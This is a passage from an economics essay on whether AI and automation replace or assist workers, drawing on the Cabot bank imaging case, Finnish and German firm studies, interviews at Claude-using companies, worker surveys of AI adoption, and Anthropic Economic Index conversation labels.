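The tax argument also applies better to a robot than to much AI software. A company that rents its invoice tool by the month deducts the fee as an ordinary expense, just as it deducts wages, so a faster deduction for equipment helps it only if the supplier passes on some of the benefit. The company does avoid the employer's payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, which is about 19 cents on an invoice check that costs $2.50 in wages. That saving is too small to explain why a company would prefer a tool that costs 50 cents per check, but it might easily be decisive for one that costs $2.40.

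Subsidies can have larger effects. Acemoglu and colleagues note that about 10% of American hospitals had electronic health records before a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, and nearly all had them within a decade. They suggest that the government could use its spending on health care and education to encourage pro-worker AI. The example shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but not whether the records replaced hospital clerks or helped them.

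### When automation opens up work

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, accept that many AI researchers set out to copy human skills, but dispute that this is bad for workers in general. If a machine takes over the one task that needs a rare skill, many more people can do the rest of the job. Agrawal and colleagues adapt one of Acemoglu's models to show when this happens.

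In the model, every job consists of two tasks. Suppose 100 workers have the skill for the first task and 400 do not. A skilled worker spends an hour on each task and completes one job, worth $100. The others are too slow at the first task for anyone to hire them for these jobs, so they earn $80 for two hours of work elsewhere. Now suppose AI can do the first task for $40 a job. Anyone could then spend both hours on the second task, which would complete two jobs, but splitting the tasks between a person and a machine loses a quarter of the output. That leaves one and a half jobs, worth $150, or $90 after paying $60 for the AI.

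If competition among employers passes that $90 on to workers, the 400 gain $10 each. The skilled workers may lose up to $10, depending on how much of the original $100 they received. Pay becomes more equal and total pay rises, even though the developer only automated a human skill. Agrawal and colleagues call this a Turing Transformation. If all the workers had already been skilled, nobody would have gained, and the same tool could have produced a Turing Trap. The outcome depends on how many people were kept out because they lacked the skill, which an engineer cannot discover by inspecting the software.

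The result depends on who owns the AI. If its supplier raised the price from $40 to $46 a job, only $81 would remain, and the 400 would gain almost nothing. Agrawal and colleagues say it is an open question whether AI companies will have enough market power to capture the benefit.

Agrawal and colleagues' clearest real example is taxi driving. London drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and now anybody with a phone can find the route. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but navigation software and apps such as Uber let far more people drive for money. Agrawal and colleagues expect something similar in medicine if AI diagnosis allows nurses and pharmacists to do more. They also note that computers and the internet, which gave people new abilities instead of copying old ones, mostly benefited workers who were already well paid.

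Acemoglu and colleagues describe the taxi market in almost the same way: established drivers lost, while newcomers and passengers gained. But they do not call the technology pro-worker, because it reduced the market value of the established drivers' expertise. The disagreement is about which workers' interests should matter more, so better forecasts of a tool's effects would not resolve it.

In a 2026 response to their paper, Gans argues that the definition of "pro-worker" is paradoxical. It requires a technology to make expertise more common, by expanding workers' capabilities, and also more valuable, which usually requires scarcity. Gans compares tools that level expertise to universal schooling, which isn't considered bad for workers even though it reduced the advantage of the few people who could already read and write.

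The comparison is good, but the paradox is less severe than it sounds. Expertise can become both more common and better paid if demand for it grows fast enough, as it has for data scientists. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that levelling could either help or harm workers, and they want to loosen licensing rules so that nurses and paralegals can use such tools.

Gans's doubts about predicting a tool's effects are harder to answer. Acemoglu and colleagues classify an AI aid for teachers as pro-worker because it would let them adapt lessons to each pupil, and they think schools might then hire more teachers. Gans replies that the same aid might let less qualified people teach well, which would make it a levelling tool. Nobody can be sure which effect would be stronger, so a developer that wanted to build only pro-worker tools would not know whether it had succeeded.

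### What each side has to show

The reply by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb is a stronger objection to the idea that developers' decisions harm workers than to the idea that developers make those decisions. In their model, AI replaces people in the first task, as its makers intended, but the effects on pay and employment are unexpected. A developer could thus determine whether AI or a person does a task without being able to foresee who benefits.

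Showing that developers determine how a tool is used would require changing the product while keeping the customers the same. For example, an invoice software supplier could switch off the approval screen by default for a random half of its customers, then count how many invoices clerks in each group still check a year later. A large difference between the groups would be evidence that developers influence how the tool is used. If most customers had switched the screen back on within a month, the employers would have decided. Testing the tax argument would require a similar comparison between companies that gained a lot from the faster deductions and companies that gained little. It would have to show that the first group replaced workers in more tasks, not only that they bought more equipment, because they could have bought it to give workers better tools.

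In the patent study, the text of patents predicted employment, which counts against the view that nobody can tell in advance what an invention will do to an occupation. But the prediction held across thousands of patents, while a developer has to predict the effects of one product on everyone whose work it touches, including both the billing clerk and the systems analyst.

Gans argues that anyone who wants the government to intervene must also identify a cost of AI that the market price leaves out, as economists do when they point to pollution to justify a tax on fossil fuels. The $5 loss in the example of the specialists would qualify. Advocates of intervention would need to measure how often companies automate for that reason and how often they do it only because the machine is cheaper.

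## Whether the same technology leads to different jobs: evidence from firms

One way to hold a technology fixed is to compare parts of a company that use it but organise the work differently. In 1994, a large American bank began using digital images of cheques in two departments on different floors, and organised the work differently in each. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs Downstairs*, found that jobs became narrower in one department and broader in the other.

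### Two floors of one bank

The bank, which Autor and colleagues call Cabot to hide its identity, was among the 20 biggest in the United States. Customers deposited about 1 million cheques a day there in 1988 and 2.8 million in 1998, after Cabot had bought several smaller banks. Federal rules required it to make the money from a local cheque available within two days, so it had to process cheques quickly. The new system used a high-speed camera to photograph both sides of every cheque, so that any authorised employee could call up the picture on a screen, and optical recognition software to read the amount.

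Downstairs, the deposit department had relied on proof machine operators. An operator might receive several hundred cheques from a supermarket, along with a deposit slip and a tape from an adding machine. The operator took out the staples, turned the cheques to face the same way, typed in each amount and compared the total with the slip. If the totals differed, the operator had to work out whether somebody had mistyped an amount, listed a cheque wrongly or lost one.

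Managers reorganised this work according to a standard template from the company that sold them the imaging equipment. The software now processed each cheque first, and by 1999 it could read the amount on about 57% of them. Pictures of the rest went to a keyer, who typed the amount from the figures. If the figures were unclear, the keyer passed the picture to a colleague who worked more slowly and also read the amount in words. Other employees prepared the paper cheques or investigated deposits that did not add up.

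| Job downstairs | Work | Staff per million cheques | Hourly pay in 1998 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof machine operator (1988) | All of the tasks below | 67 | $10.03 |
| Cheque preparer (1998) | Removes staples, turns cheques the same way | 16 | $9.51 |
| Keyer (1998) | Types amounts that the software cannot read | 15 | $10.00 plus bonus |
| Image balancer (1998) | Finds and corrects errors in deposits | 22 | $11.00 |

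Cabot therefore needed 53 people per million cheques instead of 67, about a fifth fewer. It laid no one off because the number of cheques was growing quickly. Most of the former operators retrained as image balancers, after 36 hours of classes and two weeks of help from an experienced colleague. Computers could now record how fast each keyer typed, so the bank paid bonuses for speed and accuracy, and the best keyers earned $13.50 an hour.

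Another department, upstairs, dealt with exceptions, the roughly 3% of cheques that needed individual attention. Some clerks verified signatures on large cheques, some stopped payments at customers' request, and others handled overdrafts. A cheque could pass through three or four levels before it reached someone with the authority to decide, and clerks spent much of the day looking for paper in boxes. One manager said, "People checked their brains at the door." About 30% of the clerks left each year.

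The arrangement also led to mistakes. A customer who was short of cash might write several cheques and then ask the bank to stop them. One cheque could count as a stopped payment, an overdraft and, if it was large enough, a signature to verify. Three clerks would each look for the same cheque without knowing what the others were doing, and the bank might wrongly charge the customer two fees.

The vice president in charge wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". Managers held focus groups in which clerks described what irritated them, and the clerks agreed that the bank should divide the work by customer account. One person would deal with every exception on an account, and so would know about a stopped payment before charging for an overdraft. Each clerk needed 80 hours of training for this. The bank accepted the plan and began to carry it out before the imaging system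 was ready.

The reorganisation began before imaging arrived, so the case partly separates the effect of the new jobs from the effect of the new machines. Before the reorganisation, 650 people handled 65,000 exceptions a day, or 100 each. After the reorganisation alone, 530 people handled the same number, or about 123 each. A year after imaging arrived, the department had 470 people. It reduced its staff by not replacing people who left, and high-school graduates had held almost all of the 180 lost jobs.

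Average pay in the remaining clerk jobs rose from $10.64 an hour in 1988 to $13.50 in 1998, after adjusting for inflation. The share of staff Cabot expected to work independently, show initiative or supervise others rose from 20% to 35%. Managers found it hard to teach people to see all of a customer's problems together, so they began asking applicants about problems they had solved in earlier jobs or at school. They also began recruiting college graduates for the department for the first time.

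### How much the managers could choose

Both floors ended up using less labour for the same amount of work. Downstairs, software took over entering the amounts it could read. Upstairs, the imaging system took over moving cheques between clerks. There is no sign that managers on either floor wanted to keep people on these tasks. Autor and colleagues conclude that computers create strong pressure to hand over routine tasks, as we would expect if capability and cost decide which tasks are automated. Managers could still choose how to group the remaining tasks, so the case is better evidence that they can shape the jobs that are left than that they can choose whether to replace workers.

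Cabot seems to have had a real choice, at least for a while, because some other banks introduced imaging and kept their exceptions clerks specialised. Autor and colleagues suspected that the market would eventually reward Cabot's design, but it was too early to tell.

The contrast between the two floors is harder to interpret, because the tasks differed as well as the managers' decisions. Downstairs, workers learn little from removing staples that would help them see why a deposit does not add up, while upstairs, workers who know about a stopped payment can often explain an overdraft. Autor and colleagues suggest that this is the main reason the jobs were designed differently, following Lindbeck and Snower's argument that employers combine tasks when doing one helps with another. A manager who cared only about costs might therefore have chosen narrow jobs downstairs and broad ones upstairs.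 Autor and colleagues do not think this fully explains the designs, because the managers upstairs also set out to make the work more interesting.

The managers did not determine the result alone. The equipment supplier wrote the template that the managers downstairs followed, and the clerks upstairs proposed the division by account. Federal rules also required Cabot to return each paper cheque to the bank on which it was drawn, so employees still had to package cheques that Cabot had already photographed. A change in the law could have eliminated many of those jobs without any improvement in the software. In the abstract of the study's working paper, Autor and colleagues say that a technology's short-term effects may depend heavily on regulation.

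The reorganisation accounts for 120 of the 180 jobs that disappeared upstairs, and imaging for the other 60. These shares partly depend on which change came first. Under the old division of work, three clerks might look for the same cheque, so imaging would have saved three searches, but it could save only one once a single clerk handled the account. If imaging had come first, it would probably have accounted for more of the lost jobs. The managers might also never have reorganised without the prospect of imaging. Even so, 120 jobs disappeared while the clerks were still working with paper, which is good evidence that job design can change labour demand by itself.

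Pay also rose more upstairs, by 27%. Downstairs, average pay across the three new jobs was 2% higher than the old operators' pay excluding the keyers' bonuses, and about 12% higher if every keyer earned as much as the best ones. General wage growth cannot easily explain the gap, since both departments belonged to the same bank. But some of the gap reflects the recruitment of more educated people, so it overstates what an individual clerk gained from a broader job.

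Higher pay offset much of the saving from employing fewer clerks. At $10.64 an hour, 650 clerks cost $6,916 an hour in total. At $13.50, 470 clerks cost $6,345. The department had 28% fewer people but a wage bill only 8% lower. Managers said they raised pay because competitors valued the clerks' new skills. A bank that wanted to spend as little as possible on wages might have preferred to keep the jobs narrow and use imaging for whatever work it could do, but the double fees would have continued and customers would still have been angry.

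### Computers, teams and new products

One bank's history cannot show how common such reorganisations were. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt looked for a similar pattern in about 300 large American firms. They combined data on the firms' computers from 1987 to 1994 with a survey of human resources managers in 1995 and 1996. The survey asked, among other things, whether employees worked in self-managing teams and how much control they had over the pace and method of their work.

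Firms that used more computing tended to leave more decisions to their workers and to employ more educated people. Computers also appeared to add more to output in firms that had decentralised work in this way. Bresnahan and his co-authors argued that computers, decentralised work and skilled employees were complements, meaning that each made the others more valuable.

Suppose a sales information system costs $400 a year per employee. In a firm where a supervisor has to approve every decision, employees can do little with the information, and the system adds $300 of output per employee a year. In a firm where teams can change an order or offer a discount themselves, it adds $600. Under the cost rule, only the second firm should buy the system, although the software and its price are the same for both.

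The study measured the organisation of work only once, at the end of the period, so it cannot show whether computers led firms to decentralise or decentralised firms bought more computers. Good managers may also decentralise and buy computers for separate reasons. The survey did not follow individual tasks, so the computers could have replaced people in some tasks and assisted them in others. The study's main contribution here is to make it less likely that the upper floor at Cabot was an isolated case.

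A subsidy offers a better way to find out what a technology causes, because it gives some firms a reason to buy machines while similar firms have no such reason. In *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand*, Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2022) studied a Finnish subsidy programme that sharply increased manufacturers' investment in technology. They used text analysis to match subsidised firms with comparable ones, and followed the firms and their workers over time. Employment rose in the firms that invested, and their employees' mix of skills did not change.

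Hirvonen and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between using a new machine to make the same product with less labour and using it to make something the firm could not make before. The Finnish firms mostly did the second. According to a policy brief of the same title from ETLA, a Finnish research institute, the firms wanted to produce new goods more flexibly, improve quality and deliver more reliably. The brief suggests that many Finnish manufacturers already specialised in flexible, high-value production, where machines are not mainly used to replace labour.

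This is stronger evidence about cause than the survey of American firms, as long as the matching found firms that would otherwise have developed in the same way. A firm that was already planning to expand is more likely to want a subsidy and to make a convincing case for one. Text analysis helps only if such plans appear in the documents. The result also applies most directly to firms that would not have bought the machines without a subsidy. A bank cutting costs under competitive pressure may behave differently.

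Employment at a firm can also rise when machines take over some of its workers' tasks. Suppose a factory has 100 employees, of whom 20 weld. A new robot takes over the work of 15 welders, but it also lets the factory sell a custom product that needs 25 people to design, assemble and test it. If the 15 welders move to that work and the factory hires another 10 people, employment rises to 110 even though the robot has replaced most of the welding labour. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a review of 127 studies, therefore records each study's findings on net employment and on replacement in separate columns, and it lists some studies that support a replacement effect without finding a clear fall in employment.

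The Finnish result therefore counts against inferring fewer jobs from the purchase of a machine, but less against the claim that machines do the tasks they can do cheaply. It also shows that a manufacturer can change which tasks exist by deciding to sell a different product. Cabot had little such choice, because the bank had to process whatever cheques its customers deposited.

### Robots where employees have a say

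If employers can choose how to use a machine, employees with formal influence may be able to change that choice. In theory, this influence could slow or speed up the adoption of machines. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini studied this with a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Workplaces with employee representation, such as a works council or a union delegation, were more likely to use robots, and more likely to use software for analysing data, than otherwise similar workplaces without it.

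These findings fit poorly with the idea that representation mainly blocks automation. But Belloc and his co-authors describe their results as correlations, and there are other plausible explanations. Robots may threaten jobs and so prompt employees to organise, or well-run factories may attract both investment and active works councils. Higher wages could also explain part of the pattern, because they make machines more cost-effective. This last explanation would weaken the case for reading the correlation as proof that representation leads to assistance.

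Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner studied what happened to employees after robots arrived in Germany, where employees can elect works councils and unions negotiate for much of manufacturing. They compared local labour markets whose industries installed different numbers of robots between 1994 and 2014. German firms might buy robots because business is going well, so the researchers used robot installations in other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase in German robot use that came from improvements in the technology.

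Robots reduced the number of manufacturing jobs, but existing manufacturing workers did not become more likely to lose theirs. Most stayed with the same employer, and many changed occupation there. Young people lost out because factories created fewer jobs for them to enter. An employer could therefore use a machine for an employee's tasks and move that employee to other work.

The study gives fairly strong evidence about the effect of robots in Germany, provided that robot installations abroad did not affect German workers in some other way. Its evidence about works councils is much weaker. The law that lets employees elect one applies throughout the country, and German firms have other reasons to keep people, such as the cost of dismissal and the years they have spent training apprentices. To isolate the effect of works councils, one would need to compare similar German factories that installed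 the same robots, some with a council and some without. Even then, the factories where employees elected a council might differ from the rest.

If worker voice did protect existing employees, it did little for people who had not yet joined the firm, who had no vote in the works council. Autor and colleagues mention no works council for Cabot's bank clerks, yet the bank also reduced its staff without layoffs, which high turnover made easy.

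### AI at 58 companies

Recent interviews about AI describe a similar adjustment through hiring. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Nathan Wilmers, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory conducted 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the American companies ranged from AI start-ups to century-old manufacturers, and included law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies. The researchers chose the companies for variety and did not try to make the sample representative.

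Anthropic sells the product that these companies use, so it has an interest in the findings. The sample also omits companies that tried Claude and gave up, or never found a use for it. The interviews were anonymous, which should have made people more candid, but employees and managers may still misjudge what AI has changed. Their descriptions of particular workplaces still have value, but the percentages from the interviews describe this group of customers and should not be applied to American companies in general.

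Interviewees said what benefit, if any, came from many of the uses they described. Of these uses, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% benefited employees directly, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the interviews. Most of the 7% made work less tedious. Only 1% of uses gave employees more time off.

A company can increase its output by letting software take over an employee's task and giving the employee something else to do, so the 55% and the 19% should not be read as assistance and replacement. Faisal notes that, of about 100 pieces of software that employees had built with AI and the researchers could classify, 80% automated work that people had previously done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents. Substituting software for people in individual tasks was evidently common at companies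 that valued AI mainly for producing more.

Two-thirds of the companies in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. A smaller number of companies said AI had led them to hire more. Nine had cut outside contracts for work such as software development, customer service and legal services, according to Huxiu, and one financial company had dropped more than 100 overseas contractors.

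An interviewee cannot observe how many people the company would have hired without AI, but payroll records provide a partial check. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) compared later employment at Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 with the path each firm had been on before. By late 2025, adopters had fallen behind their path by 11% more than other firms had. The gap came from less hiring rather than layoffs. It was larger in occupations exposed to AI, where employment was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

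The Danish comparison supports the interviews on how firms adjust, and it is better evidence of cause because it includes firms that did not adopt AI. Some firms may have adopted AI just as they were planning to grow more slowly, but this is less likely to be the whole explanation because the decline was concentrated in exposed occupations. The entire gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, so adopting AI did not have the same result everywhere. However, small and large firms may have bought quite different tools, and a firm's size affects what it can do with them. The fall in hiring was too small to affect employment in Denmark as a whole.

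At the companies Anthropic visited, some AI projects came from managers who wanted to automate a particular process. One company introduced an agent that checked documents against its approval rules. Managers expected it to double each reviewer's output and planned to hire over 90% fewer reviewers the following year. Huxiu reports that some reviewers then finished a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. The managers struggled to persuade people to do twice as much work and considered offering gift cards.

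A reviewer who spends two minutes on each document can process 30 an hour, while one who spends ten minutes can process only six. Both groups had the same tool and employer. Some reviewers may have had harder documents, and some of the slow ones may have been checking more carefully, so the difference does not reflect resistance alone. But it shows that the managers' decision to automate had not settled how much of the work the agent would do.

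Managers also depended on the people whose work they wanted to automate, because somebody who knew the job had to write the instructions, design the process and judge the results. One employee said that cooperating would be like building one's own coffin. This dependence gave workers some control over the tool, but that control was not secure. Five companies had removed employees who firmly refused to use AI. Some supervisors received AI-generated reports on each person's workload and errors, and could ask why output had dropped in a particular hour.

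Other uses began with employees experimenting on their own. A former airport operations manager built software for tracking vehicles. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed, built a tool for monitoring filtration and learned from Claude that the language was called Python. These employees used AI to do work that programmers had done before, or that nobody had done. AI seems to have assisted the employees, but it may have replaced programmers who might otherwise have been given the work.

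Employees had less reason to share a time-saving method if their employer would respond by giving them more work. A law firm assistant wrote better letters with AI than colleagues did, but refused to share the method even when two partners asked. An executive at another company complained that employees hid the time they saved because they wanted to spend ten hours a week walking their dogs. These are isolated stories, but they suggest that employees who benefited had good reason not to mention it, which could be one reason so few of the reported benefits went to employees.

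Experiments could also shift work onto other people. Enthusiastic users at one firm sent the IT team seven-page instructions written by Claude that took far longer to understand than to produce. An equipment maker used AI to translate its product's interface into ten languages, then withdrew the feature because it had no support staff who spoke them. In both cases AI did the task well enough, but the firm had not changed the jobs around it.

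Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. Some companies merged the work of product managers, designers, developers and testers so that one person could follow a product from start to finish. Others gave one employee responsibility for a customer from first contact to later support. At a construction company, a project manager used to phone every site each morning and compile the answers into a report for the client. An AI agent has replaced the manager in this task, and the manager now uses the freed time to talk more with clients about the project's larger problems.

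Two companies made opposite decisions about junior staff when AI could do some of their usual work. Neely describes one that decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. A law firm where AI could write first drafts of some documents kept its junior lawyers involved by having them review and revise the drafts alongside senior lawyers, so that they could still learn to judge good work. This is not a controlled comparison, since data analysis and legal drafting are different tasks and lawyers may be harder to do without. But in neither case did AI's ability to do a junior employee's task determine whether the company still wanted that employee.

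The link between reorganisation and value is based on interviewees' own ratings, and a company that has redesigned its jobs has a reason to call the result a success. Causation may also run the other way, because a company that finds AI useful has more reason to redesign jobs. Some of the benefit may not depend on AI, because merging several jobs into one removes handovers and waiting, as it did for Cabot's clerks while they were still searching through boxes of paper.

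## How much workers in the same occupation differ: evidence from task surveys and chat records

The reviewers who finished a document in two minutes and those who took more than ten worked for the same employer and used the same AI agent. Interviews at a few dozen companies can uncover such differences but can't show how common they are. To measure that, researchers have to survey thousands of individual workers or examine records of what people ask AI to do.

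### One title, many jobs

Survey answers from individual workers changed the debate about how many jobs computers could take over. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk, meaning a probability of computerisation above 70%. They gave each occupation a single probability, so either all of its workers were at high risk or none were. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, instead used an international survey in which workers described what they did in their own jobs, and estimated that only 9% of American jobs were above the same threshold.

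Bookkeeping clerks show why the two estimates differ. Frey and Osborne put the occupation's probability of computerisation at 98%. But in the survey, only about a quarter of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact, both of which computers of the time handled badly.

The method may explain some of the fall from 47% to 9%. Arntz and her co-authors used a statistical model to predict each worker's risk from their tasks, and such predictions tend to cluster around the average, so fewer of them exceed a high threshold. The 9% is therefore not necessarily a better forecast of job losses than the 47%, but the survey is good evidence that people with the same job title do different work. Both estimates were of what computers could do, not of whether anybody was using them.

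### Ten tasks for each worker

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, measured the use of generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. Between August 2025 and May 2026, they added questions to four rounds of a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Nearly 14,000 workers took part.

Nobody would read through thousands of tasks in a questionnaire, so Bick and colleagues shortened the list for each person:

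1. The worker typed in a job title, and software matched it to an occupation.
2. The worker saw the ten activities that O*NET rates as most important in that occupation, and ticked the ones they personally performed. The average was 4.7.
3. Workers who used generative AI for their jobs then ticked the activities for which they regularly used it.

The study used O*NET's detailed activities because the full task statements are long and technical. For example, it used "Proofread documents, records, or other files to ensure accuracy" in place of a statement about measuring the spacing of page elements with a printer's ruler.

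The adoption rate for a task is the share of workers doing it who use AI for it. If 200 people in the survey check invoices and 30 of them use AI to do so, the rate is 15%.

The respondents came from a commercial survey panel, so they were not a random sample. Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match official figures on age, education, occupation and other characteristics. The ranking of tasks by adoption rate changed fairly little from one survey to the next, which suggests that people weren't answering at random. The rates are probably too low, because workers may not notice AI built into other software.

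By May 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a short summary by the same researchers. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it, but at least half did so in only 40% of occupations. About 43% of tasks had an adoption rate above 20%, fewer than 3% had one above 50%, and none had one above 70%.

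Workers in the same occupation use AI for different parts of the job, so the share who use it at all can be much higher than the share who use it for any one task. Among computer and information research scientists, 87% used AI for something. The highest rate for any task in the whole survey was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

For most tasks that some people do with AI, many others do the same task without it. Capability and cost alone don't easily explain this difference, since anybody with an internet connection can use much the same chat assistants for little or no money. They can still explain some of it, because two people who tick "prepare research reports" may be writing very different reports, and one of them may work with data that can't be shared with a chatbot.

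### Exposure scores and actual use

Exposure scores, which estimate which work AI could affect, predicted average adoption better than adoption by individual workers. Bick and colleagues report that the scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks. If a score explained 100%, it would predict each occupation's adoption rate exactly. The range for occupations excludes the oldest score they tested, a 2018 measure of suitability for machine learning, which explained less than 1%.

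Eloundou and colleagues' scores come in three versions, which assume increasingly capable AI. The most cautious version explained 5% of the variation in AI use across occupations, the middle one 40% and the most generous 50%. For tasks, the figures were 7%, 34% and 44%. This improvement supports the view that capability matters, because scores that account more fully for what AI can do better predict where people use it. Bick and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey of German workers in which exposure scores predicted use only moderately well.

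Predicting whether a particular person uses AI is much harder. A worker's occupation explained about 18% of the variation between individuals, and the better of two exposure scores explained about 9%. When Bick and colleagues looked at whether each worker used AI for each task, the task explained 11% of the variation. Adding age, education, race and sex raised this to only 13%, but allowing for each person's general tendency to use AI raised it to 44%. Some people use AI for much of their work and others for almost none of it. Workers in WORKBank likewise disagreed about whether they wanted to automate the same task.

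That general tendency may not be a personal choice. A clerk whose employer blocks chatbots will report no use for any task, and so will one who dislikes them. The survey followed workers, not companies, so the jump from 11% to 44% combines the effects of workers' preferences, employers' rules, and any habit of ticking many or few boxes.

Experience may also explain some of the difference. People who were already using AI at work six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users. Enthusiasts tend to start early, so this comparison can't separate learning from enthusiasm. Bick and colleagues therefore also looked at workers who had other tasks for which AI is commonly used, such as analysing data. These workers were more likely to use AI for their remaining tasks. They estimated from this comparison that using AI for an extra 10% of one's other tasks raised the chance of using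 it for a given task by 5 to 7 percentage points.

However, that estimate comes from comparing workers either without accounting for occupation or only within broad occupational groups. When Bick and colleagues compared people in the same detailed occupation, the estimate fell to about 1 point and became too imprecise to be useful, so the evidence for learning is suggestive at best. If the learning effect is real, some of the difference between workers will disappear as the slower ones catch up.

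### Where people use AI more than expected

Bick and colleagues used the most inclusive of Eloundou's scores to predict an adoption rate for each occupation, then looked for the largest errors, some of which follow.

| Occupation | Predicted share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
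| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Operations research analysts | 61% | 33% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 21% | 49% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |

Much of the unexpectedly low AI use was in clerical work. Checking materials or documents for accuracy or compliance, which is close to what the invoice clerk does, had a predicted rate of 28% and an actual rate of 8%. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technical skills or less to gain from working faster, and that fixed procedures, compliance rules and confidential data may keep AI out of their work.

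One suggested explanation for unexpectedly high chatbot use in some occupations is that workers in them tend to have more autonomy. A special education teacher who plans lessons alone can try a chatbot without asking anyone, and may get to keep the time it saves. A receptionist following a script has fewer such opportunities.

The explanation is plausible, but Bick and colleagues inferred autonomy from the list of occupations rather than measuring it, and some occupations don't fit. Operations research analysts presumably have a lot of freedom in how they work, yet they used AI far less than predicted, while laundry workers used it more than predicted. Some of the odd results may be due to chance, because an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included. With so few people, a measured rate of 60% could easily be 20 points too high or too low.

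If autonomy does matter, the finding supports the view that employers decide how a technology is used as much as it supports the view that workers do, because a teacher who can choose whether to use a chatbot has that choice in a job whose freedom was set by the school.

### Why use is not the same as assistance

An adoption rate measures the share of workers who use AI, not whether AI replaces or assists them. A clerk who pastes in a bill and accepts the AI's answer without reading it counts as a user, and so does one who spends ten minutes disputing the answer.

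The survey by Bick and colleagues also misses tasks that AI has taken over completely, because it asked about AI only for tasks that people still performed themselves. Suppose 100 clerks check invoices and 30 of them use AI to draft a verdict, so the adoption rate is 30%. The employers of 20 of those 30 then let the tool process invoices alone, and these clerks no longer tick the task in the survey. Of the 80 who still check invoices, 10 use AI, so the adoption rate falls to 12.5% even though AI now does more of the work.

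A low adoption rate could therefore mean that AI is hardly used for a task, or that at some employers it already does the task in place of workers. For most tasks in 2025 and 2026 the first explanation is more likely, since so many people still did them without AI. But the figures alone aren't enough to tell which is true, and they will become harder to interpret as replacement spreads.

### How Anthropic labels a conversation

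Chat records come closer to showing how people use AI. For its Economic Index, Anthropic has Claude classify samples of conversations by how the user works with it. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) describes five labels, illustrated here with the invoice clerk.

| Label | Group | What the clerk might do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Ask for a verdict on a bill and take the answer |
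| Feedback loop | Automation | Ask for a verdict, report that the payment system rejected it, and let Claude try again |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Work with Claude on a letter to a supplier over several drafts |
| Learning | Augmentation | Ask how to record a partial delivery |
| Validation | Augmentation | Decide on a bill, then ask Claude to look for mistakes |

A feedback loop differs only slightly from task iteration. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. This counts as a feedback loop and therefore as automation, but if the user made a few more suggestions, the conversation might well count as augmentation. The labels also don't reflect any checking the user does outside the conversation.

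### The figures since 2025

Anthropic reports separately on its chat product, where people type messages to Claude, and on its application programming interface (API), through which companies' software sends requests to Claude.

| Period of use | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | – |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% automation |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | Mostly automation |
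| February 2026 | Slightly higher than in November | – | Automation sharply lower than in November |

The first report, published in February 2025, classified 57% of conversations as augmentation and 43% as automation. Anthropic now gives 56% and 41% for the same period, which allows for conversations that fit neither group. The latest report, from June 2026, combines chat with Cowork, the product for longer office tasks, and gives no overall split in its main findings. The series therefore has no comparable figure after February 2026.

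In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation in chat for the first time, mainly because the share of directive conversations had risen from 27% in January to 39%. Appel and colleagues suggested that Claude had become better at getting things right the first time, or that people had learned to trust it with whole tasks. By November the directive share had fallen back to 32%, although Claude had presumably not become less capable.

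Part of the August peak in automation arose because Appel and colleagues had switched to a newer Claude model to label the conversations. When they repeated the labelling with the older model, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. Directive use still rose clearly, but the four-point difference is as large as the whole fall in automation between August and November, and it could have determined whether automation overtook augmentation.

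In February 2026, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users were more likely to go back and forth with Claude and less likely to hand over a whole task, which counts against the idea that people delegate more as they learn to trust AI. Their conversations were also about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, even after Anthropic adjusted for the task, the model and the country. People who got little out of Claude may have stopped using it within six months, so the comparison may overstate how much users improved with practice.

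### Why business access looks more automated

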